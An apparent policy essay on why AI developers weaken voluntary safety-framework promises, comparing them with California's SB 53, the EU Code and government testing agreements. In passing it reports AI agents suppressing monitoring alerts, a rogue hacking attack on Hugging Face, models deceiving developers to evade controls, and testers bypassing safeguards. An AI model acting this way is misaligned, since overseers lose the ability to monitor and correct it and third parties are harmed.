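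The fines are too small to explain much by themselves. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.00014% of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. A finding that OpenAI broke the law could hurt it far more by damaging trust, and an investigation would take up senior people's time. SB 53 also can't explain why OpenAI dropped its audit promise in April 2025, because California didn't enact the law until that September.

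It is less clear that legal risk falls especially on outward-facing promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking an inward-facing promise. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. Nolan reported that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, which the group thought should trigger protections against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

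Disclosure still played a part in the dispute, because OpenAI published the model's risk rating and its reading of the rule in the system card, where critics could compare them with the framework. Publishing safety results makes it easier for outsiders to catch a company breaking its other promises. That may be the most serious legal risk of disclosure, and it would give a cautious lawyer a reason to resist publication even when the report contains nothing false.

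California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about its monitoring and secure testing environments, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The attorney general brought the case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which predate modern AI. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

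The attorney general's complaint also cites OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), these include its report that agents running inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. It is also seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

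However, deleting promises to outsiders gives a company little protection if its models cause harm. Saying less wouldn't have kept OpenAI out of trouble. The attorney general also accuses the company of refusing to provide detailed information and answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, and they based their warning on the attack itself, without citing any promise in OpenAI's framework.

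### What disclosure gives to competitors

The simplest version of economists' theory of voluntary disclosure suggests that companies' promises to publish are unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed the argument in papers published in 1981. Suppose product quality ranges from 0 to 100, with every level equally common, and buyers can't see it but sellers can prove it at no cost. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume an average of 50, so sellers with products above 50 gain by proving their quality. Once they do, buyers assume the remaining products average only 25, so sellers above 25 prove their quality too. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from disclosure.

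If AI safety worked like this, the safest developers would publish their test results and everyone would suspect the rest. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Robert Verrecchia, 1983) explains why unravelling can stop early. Disclosure may have a proprietary cost, meaning that the information helps competitors or otherwise harms the company that reveals it. If that cost is 20 in the example above, a seller at the cutoff *t* does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. So *t* − 20 must equal the average quality of the silent sellers, *t*/2, which gives *t* = 40. Sellers above 40 disclose their quality and the other 40% stay silent, including some whose products are decent.

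Disclosing AI test results can have substantial proprietary costs. Competitors can learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model how good it is at programming or biology and how its developer brought those abilities out. Giving outside testers early access reveals the model's existence to more people and may delay the launch. The rewards for disclosure are also weaker than in the textbook case, because most customers choose a model for its abilities and price. A company with excellent safety results may gain only a few customers by disclosing them.

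Ronald Dye (1985) described another way for unravelling to fail. If buyers aren't sure that a seller has any information, they can't treat its silence as proof of bad news. This often applies to AI developers, because outsiders may not know which tests a company ran. If the company promises to publish every major test result, silence means that it either skipped the tests or broke its word. Once it drops the promise, outsiders can no longer tell what its silence means, even if it still publishes most of its results.

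A promise to publish results constrains a company in a way that publishing by choice doesn't. Without the promise, the company can release its good results, which does it little harm, and withhold the awkward ones. Giving up that choice matters only when the results are bad, which is when outsiders most need the information.

The competitive argument is weaker for other promises to outsiders. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential notice to a government unless it leaks, and testers can sign confidentiality agreements. Inward-facing promises can set a developer back far more in a race, since any rival that doesn't stop gains ground while the developer pauses work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls in place, and that the new standards had required "substantial engineering work".

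Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard safety frameworks once they became inconvenient. Gallagher cites their reasoning that investors and computing providers won't keep funding enormous training runs at a company whose safety rules get in the way of returns. That is a good reason to expect companies to drop a promise to pause, but not a promise to send an official a letter, which investors would hardly notice.

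### When publishing could cause harm

Safety reports can also be dangerous to publish. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, introduced the term information hazard in a 2011 paper that distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that others could develop without the details. An attention hazard arises when publicity draws attention to something dangerous that was already available but easy to overlook.

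Tests of AI models can create all of these hazards. Suppose a company finds that its model gives useful help with one difficult stage of producing a biological weapon. The full transcripts would be a data hazard. A summary naming the stage would be safer, but it would still show a malicious reader where the model is most useful. In cyber tests, publishing which software weaknesses a model can exploit, or which requests get past its safeguards, could help attackers until the software's owners and the developer fix the flaws. Even a headline score could draw attention to a model that is unusually good at causing harm.

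The usual answer is to remove the dangerous parts and publish the rest. Anthropic does this with its Risk Reports, and says it will give outside reviewers a version with few or no redactions when its policy requires external review. Under SB 53, developers may redact documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Officials could check the redactions later without making the information public.

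Redaction has limits. Specialists have to check each report before a launch, when they are likely to be busiest, and they may miss details that are dangerous only when combined with another company's report. A note explaining a redaction can hint at what was removed. Recipients of the confidential version can leak it or have it stolen in a breach. Heavy redaction also leaves outsiders little to verify, so a company could do much of the work of disclosure and still gain little trust.

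These are good arguments for promising to publish less, but they don't justify dropping notification. A developer can tell the government that a model has crossed a threshold without including a recipe or a list of weaknesses, and SB 53 exempts the confidential reports that developers send to the state from public-records requests. Audits also pose little risk if the auditor works on the company's premises and publishes only whether the company's safety reports are accurate.

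OpenAI's April 2025 revision doesn't look like an attempt to reduce information hazards. The company promised more publication, which carries the greatest hazard, and cut audits whose findings it had never promised to publish. A company can also cite information hazards as a respectable reason to withhold facts that are merely embarrassing or commercially useful. Anthropic's possible grounds for redaction include both public safety and intellectual property. Readers can't tell which of the two a redaction protects unless the company says so or someone independent can see the original.

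### Putting prices on the promises

A small model helps to separate promises that are cheap to drop from promises that are tempting to drop. Let *K* be the cost to the company of keeping a promise, including legal risk and staff time. Let *p* be the chance that people outside notice if the company drops it, and *R* the damage that follows if they do. *V* is the promise's value inside the company, including the trouble that staff would cause if it disappeared. The price of dropping the promise is *pR* + *V*, and the company drops it when

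*K* > *pR* + *V*.

Every figure in the table below is invented, and the units are arbitrary. The value of 0.36 for *p* is based on Zhu's estimate that 64% of changes were silent, although outsiders can sometimes spot a change that the company doesn't mention.

| Promise | *K* | *p* | *R* | *V* | Price of dropping | Gain from dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a government | 1 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
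| Pause if safeguards are not ready | 50 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The company drops both the notification promise and the pause promise. It loses far less by dropping notification (0.82, against 40 for the pause), but it gains much more by dropping the pause. The claim that outward-facing promises are the easiest to cut refers to the smaller loss. A company deciding where to use its political capital would look at the gain and drop the pause first.

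The company gains so little from dropping notification that it might never do so separately. Revising a framework takes staff time, board approval and some explaining. If that burden is set at 1, a revision that only removed the notification promise would leave the company 0.82 worse off overall. But once the company has decided to rewrite the framework to remove the pause, removing notification as well adds almost nothing to the burden. If these figures are roughly right, small promises to outsiders should disappear mostly during large rewrites. OpenAI's audit promise did disappear in one, though a single case is weak evidence.

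The company would keep the notification promise if *p*, the chance that outsiders notice its removal, were above 0.45. At *p* = 1, the company would lose 2.1 by dropping the promise, more than it would lose by keeping it. A full redline could raise *p* enough with little effort. So could a rule that companies must justify every material change, provided that they treat the loss of a small promise as material and that someone reads the justification.

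Being noticed matters less if the company can dispute what happened. In February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, without publishing a new risk evaluation. When the Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson first said that the evaluation of an earlier model still applied, and later said that Google had run further tests. A week after the release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The Midas Project noticed quickly, but no independent body existed to settle the question, and Google apparently faced little penalty. In the example, if *R* fell from 2 to 0.8, the company would drop notification even if everyone noticed.

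Making the promise to pause more visible would not help preserve it, because everyone already notices when a company abandons it. A company would keep that promise only if the damage from dropping it rose from 30 to at least 40, or if the promise's value inside the company doubled.

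## The case that laws and government testing agreements made the promises redundant

Companies may also drop a promise to outsiders because a law now requires the same thing. On this view, nobody is worse off when a developer deletes its promise to warn the government if a statute already requires the warning, because officials still learn of the danger.

### Two texts for one duty

Suppose a company has promised to tell the government "promptly" about any serious accident involving its models, and the state then passes a law that allows 15 days. If the company reports an accident on day 12, it has obeyed the law but may have broken its promise. Its lawyers also have to work out whether the promise and the law mean the same thing by "serious accident". Deleting the promise would end the confusion and spare the company any liability for breaking it. Officials would lose something only if the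 promise would have made the company report sooner, such as on day 2, which would have given them ten more days to respond.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and California's SB 53 define "catastrophic risk" differently. The policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". SB 53 uses it for certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet the state's definition but might not meet Anthropic's. The company says it will handle statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

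A legal duty can also be worth more than the promise it replaces, because it binds competitors too and a company's board can't vote to remove it. Anthropic made a similar argument in December 2025, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. It wrote that the law turned the existing practices of responsible labs into formal requirements, so that companies couldn't abandon them "quietly" as models improved or competition intensified.

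The main reason to keep a promise that duplicates a law is that legislators can repeal the law or courts can strike it down, and the company would then still be committed. If the company had deleted the promise, it could restore it, but nobody could force it to.

In their own documents, Anthropic and OpenAI have both come close to arguing that laws and government testing agreements made their promises redundant, though neither gives this there as the reason for deleting a particular promise. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". That explains why Anthropic didn't copy new legal duties into the policy, but not why it removed old promises.

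A full reading of version 3.0 turns up no equivalent of Anthropic's old promise to notify the US government. Its governance section lists seven commitments, including a way for staff to report violations anonymously and the roughly yearly outside review that version 2.2 also promised. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires that outside review of a voluntary policy. This fits what the redundancy view would predict, since Anthropic kept the review, which the law didn't duplicate, and dropped the notification promise, which at least resembled a legal requirement.

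The new Risk Reports fit this argument less well. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund observe that the information in the reports looks broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require developers to report. A company trying mainly to avoid duplication wouldn't have added these reports. However, the public can read Risk Reports, whereas the similar legal reports go to officials.

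Microsoft is the clearest case of a developer citing the law as a reason to promise less. It used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, but its 2026 version promises one at least every twelve. Zhu found that Microsoft's changelog describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU Code both require a review at least once a year, but companies can still hold them more often. The promise was inward-facing, which suggests that when companies do use the redundancy argument, they don't limit it to promises to outsiders.

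The companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 meant them to last only until similar regulation arrived. California's legislature accepted in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. But it found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that the state needed mandatory, standardised reporting. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, described it as a move away from liability and towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

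### What California requires

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model has some duties. Heavier duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the dangers of models it uses only internally. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Some of the report is basic information, such as the languages the model supports and how to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe what else they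 did to follow their framework.

**Notification.** Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In the text that AGORA reproduces, four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
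- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Deception is also the only one of the four that a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

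Large developers must also send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. Officials can therefore learn about a powerful model months before the public knows it exists. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them. From January 2027 it must also publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

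A large developer must describe its use of third parties in its framework and state in each transparency report to what extent outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use any. An analysis by the California State Assembly explained that the bill only requires developers to say "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53 includes ways to avoid duplicate work. A developer can comply with the transparency report requirement by putting the same information in its system card. The Office of Emergency Services can also approve a federal rule on incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. Developers could then follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it would count as breaking SB 53. This substitution relies on the redundancy argument, but an official has to check that the two duties match before one replaces the other, whereas nobody makes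 that check when a company decides that a law has made one of its promises unnecessary.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. This is closer to Anthropic's old notification promise than California's incident reports are, because the developer gives notice before anything has gone wrong. But Anthropic's promise depended on test results rather than the amount of computation used in training.

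Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025). Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice and the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

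Signatories send most of their disclosures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before putting a model on the market, they must write a model report describing the risks they found and what they did about them. Zhu notes that they must also give the office each update to their framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, to fifteen. The public is entitled to much less, since signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

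The Code is strongest on consultation. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if it has shown that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. OpenAI's beta framework had a similar caveat about finding auditors.

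Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, which can go well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. The Future of Life Institute's examples include the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), the scores it gives to possible next words, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators need that version because a safeguarded model may refuse a question about pathogens that it could answer very well. An evaluator who sees only the refusal learns little about what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

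These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe therefore has a substitute for OpenAI's old promise to enable government access, one that doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

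The table pairs some of the earlier promises with the closest legal duties. The details differ in every row, so those who consider the promises redundant can cite it only as evidence of a near match.

| Earlier promise | Nearest duty in California | Nearest duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish key information about testing and deployment | Publish a transparency report by release day | Send the AI Office a model report, and publish a summary where necessary |
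| Anthropic: notify the US government if a model needs more than baseline safeguards | Report critical safety incidents and send summaries of internal-use risk | Notify the Commission when a model meets the computing threshold |
| Anthropic: seek input from outside experts | Describe any use of third parties | Arrange independent evaluation, with two exceptions |
| OpenAI: have outsiders audit its evaluations | Describe any use of third parties | Arrange independent evaluation, with two exceptions |
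| OpenAI: enable research and government access | None | Give evaluators adequate access, and the Commission access on demand |

### Other states and the federal government

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed within months with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols. They will have to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which makes it the closest in kind of the three states' measures to the audit promise that OpenAI dropped.

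Each new law gives outsiders another way to get information if a company deletes a promise. It also adds definitions and deadlines for the company to reconcile with its voluntary framework, which strengthens the argument about confusion. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork of state regulations", but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Washington.

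Federal action could also remove the legal duties the argument relies on. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could stop California from enforcing one. A company that had deleted its promises because of SB 53 would then be left without the promises or the legal duty.

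California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 may not show how well the new duties work, because it rests on older laws.

### Testing agreements with governments

A company might also consider a promise redundant because it has a private agreement with a government. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The institute announced that it would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute, to give the companies feedback on safety.

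The two institutes soon used this access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both in late 2024. The reports covered the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers also tried to get round Claude's built-in safeguards and usually succeeded.

In September 2025, OpenAI described later work with the institutes. It had given British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed, to look for ways to misuse its models for biology. CAISI's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

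This is much more than the general promise of government access in OpenAI's beta framework, which didn't name an agency or describe the access. Governments can also test things that private evaluators can't. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that nobody can fully study a model's usefulness for making nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that it will work with national security bodies on how to assess the risk. Officials can compare a model's answers with classified information and tell the company how serious the risk is, without publishing anything.

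The agreements are still voluntary. OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum of understanding with the British government covers technical information-sharing with the UK institute and states that it isn't legally binding. The August 2024 announcement of the American agreements gave no minimum term or conditions for leaving. Anthropic (2026) lists its work with both institutes, alongside its work with METR and other private testers, on a web page about how it is meeting its voluntary commitments.

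A company that replaces a public promise of access with a testing agreement has exchanged one voluntary commitment for another. This may still be good for safety. If OpenAI stopped giving CAISI its new models, the staff who test them would know almost at once, while a clause dropped from a framework can go unnoticed for months. But the staff might not tell anyone else. Without the published promise, the public could no longer check for itself what the company had agreed to do, and would depend on the company or the agency to announce that testing had stopped.

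### How companies divided their documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Alongside its new Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

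The two documents soon covered different risks. The compliance framework initially covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, however, no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. They found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it has in mind. Someone who read only the voluntary policy, which is better known, could easily conclude that Anthropic had stopped assessing cyber risks, even though its enforceable compliance framework covered them.

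At least one set of promises is less detailed in the compliance framework than in version 2.2. In version 2.2, Anthropic planned audits of its security programme, including independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling to see whether its controls worked, and tests by well-known outside experts. In the compliance framework, Zhu found a general statement that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's account of the revision didn't link this statement to the earlier audit plans.

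Moves like this seem to be rare. Across seven developers, Zhu counted 230 changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and only eight were relocations. If companies were mostly shifting promises into compliance documents, there should have been more relocations. But a statute could make a promise redundant even if the company never copied the duty into a document of its own, so the count isn't conclusive.

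In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new framework applied the relevant parts to "specific regulatory obligations". The new document serves as OpenAI's official framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI also uses one report on each model for both places. It uses the European term, Safety and Security Model Report, and notes that California calls it a transparency report.

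The division makes specific staff responsible for some promises. OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and decide which updates it needs. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance with the EU Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. A notification promise in a voluntary framework rarely has anyone responsible for it. If the same duty is in a compliance document, a lawyer's job includes making sure the company meets the deadline. This is probably the best practical argument for letting a legal duty replace a promise.

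OpenAI's procedure for accidents also shows that a company can follow legal reporting rules and voluntary commitments at the same time. After an incident, OpenAI checks whether the law requires a report and then whether it should contact anyone else, "including under any voluntary commitments". The second check takes little extra effort once staff have gathered the facts for the first. This weakens the claim that overlapping promises about accidents are too confusing to keep.

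### Sorting a framework by its legal source

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows, passage by passage, how much of a framework the law accounts for. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, for real developers to adapt. A key distinguishes passages that come from the core framework requirements of the EU Code or from the AI Act, passages that describe how the developer will carry out its other commitments under the Code, and passages that come from SB 53. A last category covers text that METR didn't derive directly from any of these, such as best practices and examples of methods.

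METR expanded its template as new laws were enacted. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU Code. California enacted SB 53 that September, and by November METR had added sections for internal-use risk reports and a changelog. METR says it doesn't believe the example framework is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the framework if regulation didn't require it.

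A developer could act on the redundancy argument by using METR's key to move every passage with a legal source into a compliance document and keep the rest in its voluntary policy. Some passages would be easy to sort. The template requires a developer to reassess its most capable model every six months unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is similarly safe to a model already assessed. OpenAI has nearly the same three exceptions in its Frontier Governance Framework for deciding whether to update a model report, so a separate voluntary promise to reassess would add little.

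The last category is harder, because the law depends partly on what developers do voluntarily. Signatories of the EU Code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR takes to mean one that meets and exceeds best practice. In California, a large developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Williams and Freund note that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. If one developer drops outside audits because it thinks the law makes them unnecessary, regulators can still look to the others for examples of good practice. If all developers drop them, audits may no longer count as best practice, which would weaken the legal duty that was supposed to replace the promise.

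## Whether developers cut outward-facing promises more than others

A developer that wants to move faster gains most by removing the promises that slow it down, and most of those are inward-facing. If companies cut whatever constrains them most, we would expect them to loosen the limits on their own conduct and perhaps offer more disclosure in return. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the best example of this.

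### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security, it would not train another model as capable until that security was in place. It would monitor each new model during training and pause if the new model became as capable. Anthropic also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains neither the training restriction nor the promise to delete weights.

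Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, and both depend on what its competitors are doing. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as its competitors'.

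Neither situation covers a close race in which several developers have similar models and one of them has weak safeguards. In such a race, a developer would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause.

Anthropic promises less about future security, too. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now lists the next level up only as a recommendation for the whole industry. That level roughly matches the fourth on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, and Williams and Freund describe it as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic says it will work towards the recommendations but can't commit to following them alone.

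### What it offered outsiders instead

In the same revision, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if withdrawing the model would make little difference because of rival models.

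The second kind of argument, that a model adds little to the existing danger, is called a marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies heavily on one to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. If Anthropic also judges that industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Version 2.2 had no such reporting scheme.

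Anthropic also began publishing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals such as keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic can change these goals, but says it will try not to make them easier simply because it is failing to meet them. Past Roadmaps stay online, so readers can check whether a goal has become easier.

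The third addition is external review, in which an outside organisation receives a nearly complete Risk Report and publishes its criticisms. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish anything except confidential information. But Anthropic only has to arrange a review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is also "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, although its staff can see the unredacted text and object. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said that none of its models required external review yet, but that it was running pilots.

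Anthropic also cut promises to outsiders. It dropped its promise to notify the US government. It had also promised to seek input from outside experts, but now says it will "usually" seek their feedback on Risk Reports. It added a narrower promise to officials. If its models could help skilled teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share policy recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic could keep that promise without telling anyone which of its models had become dangerous.

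### Why Anthropic said it could not pause alone

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would have to act against its own interests for all of them to be safe. The danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

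Whether a pause by a careful developer reduces the risk of catastrophe depends largely on how much it helps less careful companies, and version 3.0 gives no estimate of that. To take invented numbers, suppose the careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 3, for a total of 4. A pause removes the careful developer's 1 point. If its customers and researchers then move to the rival, which expands and now adds 5 points, the total rises to 5. If the rival's contribution rises only to 3.5, the total falls to 3.5.

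Anthropic had two further reasons. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, but found a wide "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

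Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for more advanced models without help. RAND's fifth security level, aimed at the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

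These are reasons to drop an inward-facing promise, but they do little to explain why Anthropic dropped the notification promise. Telling the government about a dangerous model doesn't slow a company down or let a rival get ahead.

### Whether reports can replace a limit

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would press the US government for regulation.

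They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which might leave it behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would give it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more. They prefer the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a commitment it won't follow.

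If the footnote already allowed Anthropic to go ahead, the change in February 2026 was smaller than the headlines suggested, but it still changed the starting point. The old policy required Anthropic to meet the higher standard unless it could justify an exception. The new one starts from a lower standard and requires more only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors do more. In doubtful cases, which seem likely because the tests are ambiguous, the policy now favours going ahead, where it used to favour caution.

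Critics of the exchange reply that reports don't stop anything. Anthropic could publish a Risk Report concluding that the danger is unacceptably high, explain why it is continuing anyway, and still comply fully with its policy. Williams and Freund accept much of this. They note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so until outside review becomes routine it "will effectively be grading its own homework". They also doubt that a worrying report would cause nearly as much alarm as a real pause.

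The reply to the critics is that publication can restrain a company by making it explain itself. Karnofsky has described how Anthropic staff hesitated to loosen safeguards when they knew they would have to justify the change in writing. But that pressure works best on small decisions, where explaining the change is awkward and loosening the safeguard brings little benefit. It is unlikely to stop a launch worth billions of dollars, which is where a promise to pause was supposed to matter.

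The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) was similarly mixed. It praised Anthropic's "industry-leading transparency" and its commitments to third-party audits, but found that safety frameworks across the industry had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. This is roughly what we would expect if the industry had replaced limits with disclosure, but the index compares companies at one moment, so it can't show what they gave up.

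### New promises to outsiders in September 2026

Developers made several new promises to outsiders in September 2026, which they would have been slow to do if they found such promises burdensome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay on 12 September for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would match it.

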